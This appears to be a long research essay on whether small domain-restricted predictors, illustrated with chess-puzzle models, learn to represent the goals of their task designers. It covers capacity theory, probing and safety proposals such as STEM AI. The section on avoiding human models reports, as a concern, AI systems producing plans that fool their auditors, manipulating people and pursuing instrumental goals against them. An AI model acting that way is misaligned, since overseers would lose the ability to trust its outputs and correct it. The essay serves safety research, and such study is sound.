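# Model size and whether domain predictors represent the goals of those who design their tasks

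## Why the size of a restricted predictor might matter

A domain predictor is a machine-learning model that learns to predict data or answers within one field, such as chess or chemistry. Its developers train it on tasks from that field and leave out the web text, books and conversations from which general-purpose models learn about people. Some AI safety researchers like such models because a system that has learned chemistry but nothing about people should be bad at deceiving them.

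A task designer, the person or process that picks the tasks, has some purpose in picking them, and that purpose leaves traces in the data. A domain predictor might learn only domain regularities, patterns that hold because of how the field works, whoever set the task. It might also come to represent what the designer was trying to do. One conjecture is that only large models learn to represent the designer's goals, and only after they have learned the field itself. If so, a developer could deliberately keep a model small so that it learns chemistry, for example, without representing the goals of whoever set the problems.

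### A coach who sets chess puzzles

Suppose a chess coach publishes a weekly sheet of twenty puzzles, each showing a position in which the solver has to find the winning move. Each sheet teaches one motif, such as the fork, where a single piece attacks two others at once, or the pin, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. A model reads the puzzles in order, along with the solutions to the earlier ones, and predicts the solution to the next. Its input contains only positions and moves, not the lesson plan or the word "fork".

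Real data come fairly close to this. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) describes the public puzzle collection of the chess website Lichess. A chess engine picked its more than 5 million positions from 300 million games, software assigned theme labels, and players' votes refined the labels. The designer is mostly a program with a rule for what counts as interesting. The generator in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) is closer to the coach because it produces puzzles for requested themes, including the fork, the pin and a couple of dozen other tactics. An experimenter could use such a tool to play the coach and change the lesson at will.

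The least the model could learn about the coach is a side effect of the coach's goal: every puzzle has exactly one winning move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) notes that Lichess guarantees this for its own puzzles. An ordinary position, by contrast, may have several winning moves or none. A model can use the guarantee to rule out moves. If two captures lead to equally good positions, neither can be the answer, because if one won, the other would too. The rules of chess don't require a single winning move, but puzzles have one because coaches like answers they can mark. A model needs no notion of a coach to use this fact, and since the fact never changes, a fixed bias in the network is enough.

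An intention-level abstraction is an internal variable that tracks what the designer is trying to achieve and that the model uses to predict across many tasks. For example, a chess puzzle designer might choose the fork as the motif one week and the pin the next, so the model has to infer the motif from the early puzzles and apply it to the later ones. In fork week, a model with such a variable gives more weight to a knight move that attacks both king and rook than to a pin that looks about as promising.

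A representation of an agent, someone who acts on goals and beliefs, would be even richer. A model with that representation could predict things it couldn't predict from the current motif alone, for instance that a coach whose students failed a worksheet on forks will assign forks again.

Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the next. If an experimenter plants puzzles with two winning moves and the model's accuracy drops, this shows that the model relies on uniqueness, but it is not evidence about motifs. If the experimenter keeps a position fixed and changes the other puzzles on the sheet, the predicted move may change from a pin to a fork. That looks like a goal variable, though a running count of recent forks would produce the same shift. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need to test predictions that a count of past moves does not cover, such as which kind of position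 comes next or how hard it will be. Even a clean goal variable falls well short of representing an agent, just as a thermostat's dial tracks what the householder wants without representing the householder.

### Why some researchers want to leave people out

The safety worries are mainly about models of agents, especially humans. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) make the case for avoiding human models, and their main argument concerns audits. For example, an AI system might design a transit network for a city, and people might inspect its plans in a sandbox and find that they look good. If the system has no model of people, the plans probably look good because they are good. But if it models what people approve of, the plans may look good because they suit the judges. Human modelling raises the mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) between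 the system's outputs and the judgement used to audit them, so the audit is no longer independent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They concede that a weaker form of the problem remains without any human model, because developers who keep debugging until a design passes inspection are also selecting for designs that fool them.

They also argue that if a programming slip flips the sign of a system's objective, the outcome is better if the objective was to solve puzzles than if it was to satisfy human values. A faulty system that understands people can also find the mistakes people are likely to make. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

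In the same post, Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract tasks such as puzzle solving carry information about whoever designed the puzzles, especially when someone has tuned them to encode human problems. Restricting the data to one field therefore reduces what a model could learn about people but does not eliminate it. Whether a given model actually learns what remains may depend partly on its size.

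Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a development plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internals, to check that it considers nothing outside that sandbox. Hubinger thought the economic value could be very large, for example in protein folding, but listed serious doubts. In the limit, the best-performing STEM systems would probably have instrumental goals that put them at odds with people. A model that considers only its sandbox might still build other models that look beyond it. STEM AI also could not help with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because its safety depends on not thinking about people. It might speed up technology, including the building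 of other AI systems, without making those systems any safer. Limiting a model's size would be a cruder way than inspection to keep it from thinking about people.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, raised a drawback of this strategy in a conversation with Garrabrant (transcript in Bensinger 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*). People who supervise a system's reasoning as well as its answers give it information about themselves, because it learns what satisfies them. Similarly, a coach who comments on every step of a student's thinking reveals much more than one who marks only the final move. A developer who insists on a system without human models therefore gives up human oversight of how the system reasons, and Shah thought such oversight could add a great deal of safety. He also doubted that the protection would last. A system somewhat smarter than people might be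 safer for knowing nothing about them, but a far more capable one with goals of its own would have reason to learn about them and could do so quickly.

Garrabrant accepted that oversight of reasoning carries information about people. He replied that someone looking inside a network might be able to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but he saw little hope of distinguishing a system that models its overseer in order to help from one that does so in order to manipulate. He therefore thought the enforceable rule was to forbid all modelling of people. He also argued that both approaches deserve work because they carry different kinds of risk, and that hardly anyone was working on his. He thought there was only a small chance that systems without human models would be enough to avert disaster. Shah agreed that the risks differ in kind but still would not have spent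 resources on Garrabrant's approach, because he judged the oversight route more than a hundred times as likely to work.

Much of this disagreement is about how good inspection will get. Garrabrant's position requires less of inspection, but an inspector still has to notice a model of people while it is rudimentary. A goal variable in a chess network is about as rudimentary as such a model could be.

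A predictor without goals of its own can still model humans. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Scientist AI Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true and is never rewarded in training for the consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit LawZero, intend it to predict other agents' planning and deception as facts about the world, so an intention-level abstraction would not be a defect in that design. Their safety argument covers only hidden goals that arise within the Predictor, not human misuse or honest error.

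### Capacity, probes and interventions

A model's capacity is how much it can represent. It is usually measured by parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the network, or by width, the number of units in a layer. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) defined capacity more precisely as the most information about a dataset that training can store in a model, across all possible sources of data. They trained small language models on random strings, which offer nothing to learn but the strings themselves, and increased the amount of data until storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of transformers (the network design behind most language models), again with storage growing roughly in line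 with parameter count.

Morris and colleagues also separate what a model stores about its particular dataset from what it stores about the process that generated the data. For the chess model, the coach is part of that process. Identifying the current motif among thirty takes fewer than five bits, which the network can keep in its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading a sheet. But the network needs parameters to infer the motif and apply it to a position.

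To find out whether a network contains such a variable, researchers often start with a linear probe. They record the activations h at some layer, label each recording (fork week, pin week), and fit a simple classifier g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned weights and g converts the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on sheets not used to fit it, the activations contain the information in a form that a linear map can extract.

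A probe's ability to recover information from a network does not show that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of models. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the label. The information may be left over from earlier processing and never used by later layers. A sufficiently flexible probe can even fit noise. Leftover information is a particular concern in the chess example because the input includes the earlier solutions, so a probe could recover the motif from a network that simply carries its input forward. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the probe with one trained on random labels and one trained on random representations, and those controls would be essential here.

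Showing that a network uses the information a probe finds requires changing the network's activations while it runs and observing the output. One method is to remove the component of the activation vector h along the probe's direction w, by replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and check whether predictions get worse. If they do not, the network may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Another method, activation patching, copies the component from one run into another. The experimenter would take it from a run on a fork sheet, insert it while the model reads a pin sheet with the same position, and check whether the predicted move shifts towards a fork. A shift is evidence that the model uses the information, although the edit may also have disturbed other things.

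Experiments show that a model does not always use the information a probe can read from its activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from a 9-billion-parameter language model, and split the model's activations into separate features. Deleting features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped between 13 and 27 percent of true-or-false answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found late-layer activations from which a probe read the count accurately but which had no effect on the output. It also found the reverse in middle layers, where activations affected the output although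 a probe could barely read the count from them.

### The hypothesis in testable form

Suppose chess models that differ only in width are all trained on the same sheets for the same number of steps. Let N₁ be the smallest width at which a model reaches a fixed standard of competence in the domain, say solving 90 percent of new puzzles, with the puzzles shuffled so that the motif gives no help. Let N₂, the onset size, be the smallest width at which an experimenter can detect an intention-level abstraction under this training setup. Detection means that a probe beats its controls and that an intervention along its direction changes the predictions as expected. The hypothesis is that N₂ is larger than N₁. A model below N₁ that passed both tests would refute it for that setup. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

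N₂ might be larger because chess matters on every puzzle and the motif only on some. In the simple networks of *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), wider models learn features further down a ranking by usefulness.

But the chess example also suggests a reason to expect the opposite. Each puzzle has one winning move, which a perfect player can find without knowing the week's motif. The motif helps only a solver that cannot calculate everything, such as a beginner who guesses a fork because it is fork week. The coach's goal would then help weak models most, which tend to be the small ones, and a larger model might even stop using it. If the model must also predict which puzzle comes next, however, even a strong model could benefit from the goal, because chess skill does not reveal what the coach will set. The order of N₁ and N₂ may therefore depend on what developers ask the model to predict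 as much as on its size.

Measurement also biases the estimated onset size upward. As Barez and colleagues stress, a failed probe does not prove that a variable is absent, so an experimenter can easily miss a goal variable that a small model represents in a form that is hard to detect. Barring false positives, the measured onset size is an upper bound on the true one. A developer who wants to stay below the onset could therefore exceed it without knowing.

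## How a model of limited size chooses what to learn

Everything a chess model could learn from the coach's sheets competes for its limited capacity, including how the pieces move, the common mating patterns and the week's motif. After each batch of examples, training adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the prediction error, or loss. What a small model learns therefore depends largely on how much each piece of knowledge lowers the loss. Writers on language models first described the resulting order informally, and researchers later derived it exactly for a simple network.

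### The last bits of text prediction

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, prompted by OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, describes what a model picks up as it learns to predict English. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to occur together brings it below 3, and at around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense. After that, each gain is tiny. If a sentence says that Janelle ate ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, every reader notices, but always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing, reduces the total by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering who is alive and who is dead reduces it by far less.

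People predict text at roughly 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argues that most of what we call intelligence lies in the gap between a good model and a person, including the understanding of other minds needed to follow a dozen schemers at a dinner party. The essay summarizes this as "The last bits are deepest." The same intuition supports the hypothesis that a small domain predictor would use up its capacity on the surface of the domain before it learned anyone's purposes. Gwern lists a similar possibility among the reasons for doubt, that a model might be too small to absorb more than surface signals, or might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

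In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021) accepted that loss would keep falling as models grew and that perfect prediction would require a large share of human abilities, but questioned how soon models would gain those abilities. They might all come only with the last reduction in loss, a reduction too small to measure without a vastly larger test set. nostalgebraist no longer endorses the whole post, and its forecast that larger models would add no fundamentally new strengths has held up poorly. But if a chess model would learn a coach's goal only with such a small final reduction in loss, no model of practical size would learn it, and a size limit would be unnecessary.

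Both arguments concern general text, where any one person's purposes affect very little of the data. Learning the pronoun rule saves so few bits there because a pronoun's gender is seldom in doubt, but a model trained only on sentences like the one about Janelle would learn it early. Restricting the data to one field similarly increases the share that the task designer influences. A coach's habits affect a negligible part of the web, but they may affect every puzzle on the coach's own sheets.

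Models don't always learn surface patterns before abstract ones. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes transformers trained on artificial grammars, ten for each grammar. They learned the most global dependencies first and more local ones later, and early in training they were already systematically predicting sequences they had never seen. These results concern the order of learning within a training run on toy languages, and they don't show what a smaller model would leave out.

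### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned the informal picture into a quantitative theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They supposed that models learn indivisible pieces, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network should learn those first, and a larger network should get further down the same list.

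To get a formula, they assumed that the k-th quantum matters on a fraction of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive α, and that every quantum removes the same amount of error when it matters. The remaining loss of a model with the first n quanta is then proportional to n^−α. If each quantum takes C parameters, a network with N parameters holds about N/C quanta. On this account, a network would need about 200C parameters to learn a designer's goal that came 200th on the list, however deep or shallow the goal is.

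Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some of which came up much more often than others. In each subtask, the network had to compute whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. They trained networks with between 10 and 500 hidden units. Networks learned each subtask above a rough threshold size and failed to learn it below that size, and more frequent subtasks generally had lower thresholds. This pattern was noisier when they varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns. If so, two models of the same size could differ in whether they have a piece of knowledge when that size is near the threshold for learning it.

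The evidence from real language models is weaker. When Michaud and colleagues compared models of 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, predictions of most tokens (words or parts of words) improved at several sizes instead of jumping at one. They suggested that most predictions draw on several quanta, but conceded that the underlying learning might be smooth, with no quanta. They also sorted the smallest model's confident, correct predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same parameters. In one group, the model was continuing a numerical sequence, a fairly abstract skill for a model of that size.

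*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to models that read the same data many times. Repetition doesn't create new examples of rare skills, so parameters and unique data jointly limit how many quanta a model can learn. A large chess model trained on a few hundred sheets might therefore fail to learn a goal despite having ample capacity for it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, but can accurately predict how it falls with model size, which matters more here.

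*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises a more serious objection, that the theory treats skills as independent of each other. Michaud and colleagues had already suggested that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. A model can't favour forks until it can recognize one, which requires knowing how knights move. Such dependencies are a real reason to expect a model to learn at least some of the domain before the designer's goal. But the only concepts it has to learn first are the ones the goal is built from. It could learn that this is fork week while knowing almost nothing about endgames.

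### Feature utility and critical width

A pattern's usefulness depends on both how often it appears and how much it matters when it does, and a rare pattern can matter a great deal. *Why Larger Models Learn More*, by Jing Huang, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, accounts for both factors and proves which features a network of a given width should keep.

The proof concerns a mixture of regression tasks, in which a model predicts numbers from an input x, a long list of random values. Task k comes up with frequency π_k, and its correct answer depends on certain weighted sums of those values. These sums correspond to directions in the input and are called the task's features. Feature j of task k accounts for λ_(k,j) of the variance in the answer, which is the squared error a model makes if it ignores the feature.

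The model has an encoder, shared by all tasks, that compresses the input into N numbers, where N is the model's width. A separate decoder for each task turns those numbers into an answer. The model receives the identity of the current task along with the input, so it doesn't have to infer which decoder to use, and the tasks compete only for space in the encoder.

The utility of a feature is how often it matters multiplied by how much error it removes when it does:

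u_(k,j) = π_k λ_(k,j)

With the best possible decoders, the model's error on a task is the variance of the features that the encoder fails to keep. Averaged over the mixture, the loss is

L = Tr(M) − Tr(UᵀMU)

Here U is the encoder, a matrix whose N columns are the directions it keeps, and M is a matrix that adds up the features of all the tasks, weighted by task frequency. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the loss of a model that keeps nothing, and the second is how much the N kept directions reduce that loss. By a theorem of Ky Fan, the second term is largest when the encoder keeps the N directions in which M is largest (its top eigenvectors). Huang and colleagues assume that features are orthogonal, meaning they don't overlap, and that no two tasks share a feature. The size of M in each feature's direction then equals that feature's utility, so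 the best encoder keeps the N features with the highest utility. This is a version of principal component analysis applied to tasks weighted by frequency.

The critical width of a feature is the smallest width at which a model learns and keeps it. For a rare feature r competing with a set of common tasks, it is

N_crit = min{N : μ_N ≤ π_r λ_r}

where μ_N is the N-th highest utility among the common tasks' features. To see why, suppose an encoder turns one of its directions by an angle θ, away from a common feature of utility μ and towards the rare one. The loss changes by (μ − π_r λ_r) sin²θ. If the common feature is more useful, any turn raises the loss and training turns the direction back. If the rare feature is more useful, it takes the place over.

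Huang and colleagues checked these predictions on mixtures of 32 tasks. In the simplest case, every task had a single feature of equal variance, so the theory predicts that a network needs width k to learn the k-th most common task. The trained networks matched this to within the spacing of the widths tested. In another set of runs, the rarer tasks were also more complex, with their variance spread over more features. Networks then learned some features of a rare task before the minor features of more common ones, so frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not help narrow networks learn the tasks that didn't fit.

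### Where a designer's goal would rank

Given some assumptions, we can use the formula to work out when a model would learn a coach's goal. Suppose that the i-th domain feature of chess has utility 1/i², so the utilities are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Suppose also that knowing the motif removes 0.04 units of error on the puzzles where it appears, and that representing it takes one unit of width.

If the motif shows in 1 percent of puzzles, its utility is 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004. The 50th domain feature has the same utility, 1/2500, so the critical width is 50. If the motif shows in every puzzle, its utility is 0.04, the same as the fifth domain feature's, so the critical width is 5. This treats a goal that shows in every task as a feature the tasks share, which the original setup excludes. But the formula for the loss doesn't depend on that exclusion, and the utility of a shared feature is the sum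 of its utilities in the separate tasks.

| Share of puzzles in which the goal shows | Utility of the goal | Critical width | Domain error left by a model one unit narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 | 5 | 13% |
| 25% | 0.01 | 10 | 6% |
| 10% | 0.004 | 16 | 4% |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 50 | 1% |

The critical width is inversely proportional to the square root of how often the goal shows up, so a goal that shows up a hundred times as often has a critical width ten times smaller. The square root follows from the assumption that feature utilities fall off as 1/i². In a domain where they fall off faster or more slowly, the relation would be different.

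In this example, N₁ is the width at which a model becomes competent in the domain, and N₂ is the onset size. Competence here means removing 90 percent of the domain error, which takes six domain features. If the goal shows in 1 percent of puzzles, a model becomes competent at width 6 (N₁) and learns the goal at width 50 (N₂), as the hypothesis predicts. If the goal shows in every puzzle, the model learns it at width 5 and becomes competent only at width 7, because the goal takes up one of its units.

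Whether a model learns a goal before or after the domain depends as much on the standard of competence as on the goal. If competence means removing 99 percent of the domain error, a model needs 61 domain features, and it learns even the goal that shows in 1 percent of puzzles before it reaches that standard. If a domain has a long tail of ever less useful features, a model never finishes learning it. The claim that goals come after the domain is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the standard.

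Under this model of learning, whether a model learns the motif instead of the fifth or the fiftieth domain feature depends only on how much error each removes, not on how abstract each is. The hypothesis therefore holds only when the goal adds little to prediction, either because the goal is rarely evident or because knowing it helps little when it is. Developers who want to know whether a small model would learn their goals would have to estimate how much those goals improve prediction, which they can't infer from how abstract the goals are.

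Real chess differs from the example in several ways, which have opposing effects. The motif might take more than one unit of width to represent. If its 0.04 units were spread evenly over four features, each would have a quarter of the utility, and the width at which the first of them enters would double, to 10 or 100. The example assumes that one unit is enough for the motif, but how compactly a model can represent a goal is a question about description length.

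The assumption that features don't overlap is also doubtful. The motif overlaps with skill at calculation, so its utility could fall as models get wider, whereas the theory holds each feature's utility fixed. Dependence between skills pushes the motif's utility up with width instead, since a motif is useless to a model that can't yet recognize a fork.

Finally, the theory covers only linear models, in which each feature contributes to the answer independently of the others. A motif, however, changes how much weight a knight move deserves in a given position. The theory also assumes that the model is given the identity of the task, whereas a model of the coach's goal would have to infer the current motif from earlier puzzles. The widths in the table therefore illustrate a mechanism and do not indicate the size of a real chess network.

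### How common tasks erase what a model learned from rare ones

Utility determines what the best encoder of a given width would keep. Training might still fail to find that encoder, because rare tasks appear only occasionally and the model must retain what it learned about them in between.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has one unit and two tasks, one common and one rare. The unit's direction lies between the two tasks' features, at an angle θ from the common task's feature. Updates on the rare task increase θ, and updates on the common task reduce it. When θ is small, G common updates in a row multiply it by about (1 − 2η)^G, where η is the step size. If η is 0.01 and there are 100 common updates between two rare ones, only about 13 percent of the progress on the rare task remains. With two units, each can specialize in one task, and common updates no longer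 undo progress on the rare one.

This affects wider models less because the common tasks exert a weaker pull on them. Once a model has learned most of what it can from the common tasks, its errors on them are small, and so are the resulting updates. Huang and colleagues proved that the combined pull of the common tasks is at most 2√(λ₁δ), where λ₁ is the highest utility among those tasks' features and δ is the model's remaining error on them. In the chess example, λ₁ is 1, and δ is about 0.18 for a model with the top five domain features and about 0.02 for one with the top 50, so the upper bound falls from 0.85 to 0.28.

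To separate forgetting from rarity, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time and then presented it in one concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving. Longer gaps impaired learning of the rare task at every width, but far more in narrow networks. Performance on the common tasks hardly changed.

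This mechanism, called gradient interference, implies that the order of the training data can affect the onset size. A small model would find a motif harder to retain if the coach set all its puzzles in one week each year than if the same number were spread evenly over the year. Developers usually shuffle their data, which shortens the gaps between examples of a rare pattern and helps a small model retain it. If the coach's goal shows in every puzzle, there are no such gaps, so forgetting does not keep the model from learning the goal.

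### Tests in language models

Huang and colleagues then tested the account in real language models. They trained versions of OLMo, an open model family, at five nominal sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary training text. The versions differed mainly in the width of their hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 4,096 units. The smallest had 8 layers and the others had 16.

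They added tasks to this text that would be new to any model. They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that indicates whether the first has the lower number. In the sequence "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" stands for true. In the modular-addition task, the third token's number is the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and training included only half of them. To answer the rest, a model had to work out the hidden numbers instead of memorizing pairs.

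The researchers varied how often a task appeared, from a share of 7.8 × 10⁻³ of the training data down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or one example in every ten batches. Larger models learned the rare tasks much better and also did well on pairs they had not seen. When the comparison task made up between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the data, models of all sizes were about equally good at it once they reached the same level of skill in general language prediction, though larger models got there sooner. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, about one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another while the larger ones continued, and the larger models also did better for the same amount of computation. On modular addition, only the larger models went from memorizing to generalizing, and only when the task appeared at higher frequencies.

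The models that learned the comparison task did represent the hidden order. In the first layer, Huang and colleagues found a single direction that tracked each token's place in that order. When they swapped the value along this direction between examples, the model's answer changed as predicted 96 percent of the time. An intention-level abstraction would have to pass this kind of intervention test, and the hidden order does. It also appeared sooner and more clearly in larger models and in those trained on the task more often.

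Forgetting also played a part. At the same overall frequency, models that received 100 examples every 100 batches ended with a higher loss on the task than models that received one example in every batch. The researchers also measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the task, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same direction. The average was below 0.0001 in the 1-billion-parameter model, so ordinary text barely disturbed the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, it was 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, which the researchers attribute to random collisions.

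These experiments show that competition for capacity can prevent a small language model from learning an abstract structure, and that the outcome depends on how often the structure matters. The experiments test only half of the utility formula, because the researchers controlled frequency but not complexity. They also chose frequencies typical of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, and did not try models larger than 4 billion parameters or unusually long training.

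The data contain no task designer in the relevant sense. People invented the hidden order, but it never changes, so for the model it is a domain regularity, like the way a knight moves. With a modest change, the researchers could bring the experiment closer to the question about goals. They could prepare thirty hidden orders, use one per document, and let the earlier examples in each document reveal which one applies. A model would then have to infer a choice someone had made and apply it across tasks, as the chess model must with the coach's motif. By varying the share of documents that contain such examples, the researchers could measure how the onset size depends on how often the choice matters.

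## When the designer's goal is the shorter description

Learning a designer's goal takes up space that a small model could use for something else, but it can also save space. Someone who knows that the coach is teaching forks this week can roughly guess what is on the sheet without remembering all twenty puzzles. If a goal can replace many separate facts, small models might be more likely to represent it than large ones, which have room for the facts, and this would be the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

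### Predicting people by what they want

The idea that goals are a shortcut to prediction comes from the philosophy of mind. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we work out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

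Dennett (1991) uses chess as an example in *Real Patterns*. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and assuming that the player wants to win helps us find those. He estimates that we can usually rule out about 90 percent of the legal moves by taking the intentional stance. Cutting the candidates to a tenth saves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per move, provided the player's actual move is among those left.

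*Real Patterns* also ties the reality of a pattern to the length of its description. Copying a picture of 900 black or white dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the picture shows regular stripes with a few stray dots, describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. For Dennett, a pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has found it. The paper's most extreme case is a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. An observer could predict what the computer will do by calculating the states of trillions of cells over many thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move.

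A compact description can be useful even when it makes mistakes. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes few. Both do better than chance, and Jones may earn more, because a simple pattern is quicker to apply and leaves time for more bets. A small model lacks the capacity for Brown's pattern, so something like Jones's may be the best it can do.

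At the other extreme, Dennett's *True Believers* discusses an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians were so good at physics that they could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from the particles involved. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to him. Dennett replies that they would still miss something real, because the broker could have placed the same order in countless physically different ways with the same effect on the market. But the example shows that a predictor with enough capacity can predict everything correctly without representing a goal.

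A chess network of any size can't do what the Martians do, because its input contains only positions and moves, with no information about the particles in the coach's brain. Its realistic alternatives to representing the goal are to memorize the puzzles or to summarize them.

Attributing a goal to something doesn't always help predict it. Dennett points out that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, but describing it that way doesn't improve anyone's predictions. A coach who always set the same mixture of puzzles would be a similar case, because a model could learn the mixture and would gain nothing from knowing the coach's goal.

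### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule that maps what it has seen and done to its next action, and as an agent by giving a utility function, which scores outcomes, and assuming that the system mostly picks the actions that score best. The same system can be described both ways. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating below the set temperature" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". Describing the move-choosing network of the Go program AlphaGo as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at Go is easy to state.

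To decide between the descriptions, Orseau and colleagues average over many possible devices to get M_d, the probability of the observed actions if the system is a device of some kind. They do the same over possible goals to get M_g. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Within each average, a description of length ℓ bits can have a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Each extra bit halves that weight, so a bit is worth including only if it at least doubles the probability of the observed actions.

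The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which makes 24 situations with four possible actions in each. Under the agent description, it had one of the four balloons as its goal and could make mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device description. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would have been enough, the agent description still made its path more probable.

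In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one, much as a coach might change the motif. An agent description with a single fixed goal did worse than the device description, but one that allowed the goal to change beat the device description by about 49 bits. So a model that represents the coach's goal may predict worse than one that represents no goal, unless it can detect when the goal changes.

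These comparisons favor the agent description because Orseau and colleagues worked out the best route to each balloon in advance and didn't count that planning as part of the description. They recognize the problem in a related setting, where devices are penalized for computing time but agents aren't penalized for planning. They warn that everything may look like an agent in that setting, and suggest penalizing the length of the goal more heavily to compensate. A neural network that represents a goal must also contain whatever turns the goal into predictions.

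### The coach's puzzles in bits

Suppose the coach has published 2,000 puzzles in a hundred weekly sheets, and a model has to predict what is in them. Some details of each puzzle are random and take the same number of bits to record under every description, so we can leave them out. Suppose the rest takes 20 bits per puzzle. A complete list then takes 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 bits.

Alternatively, the model could store the coach's goal in 100 bits, along with a 10,000-bit procedure for working out which puzzles serve that goal. Together they take 10,100 bits, however many puzzles there are. They become the shorter description once there are more than 505 puzzles, which is after about six months of sheets.

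But the list is easy to beat. A plain summary would record which kinds of puzzle appear and how often, and that puzzles on the same sheet tend to share a motif. Suppose this takes 3,000 bits. As long as the coach carries on as before, the summary predicts the puzzles as well as the goal does, and it is 7,100 bits shorter.

| Description | Length for 100 puzzles | Length for 2,000 puzzles | Extra bits per puzzle after a change of plan |
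|---|---|---|---|
| List of puzzles | 2,000 | 40,000 | 20 |
| Goal and procedure | 10,100 | 10,100 | 0 |
| Summary of the distribution | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2 |

Representing the goal can make up for its extra length only if the coach changes the puzzles for a reason. For example, the coach might start setting endgames because the students keep losing them at tournaments. A model that represents the coach's aim of winning tournaments could anticipate this change, whereas the summary still describes the old mixture. If representing the goal saves 2 bits per puzzle after the change, recovering the 7,100 bits takes 3,550 puzzles, or more than three years at twenty puzzles a week.

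Even this assumes that the model never updates its summary. If it did, it might lose those 2 bits only on the first two sheets after each change, for a total of 80 bits per change. The goal would then need about 89 changes of plan to save as many bits as it adds to the description.

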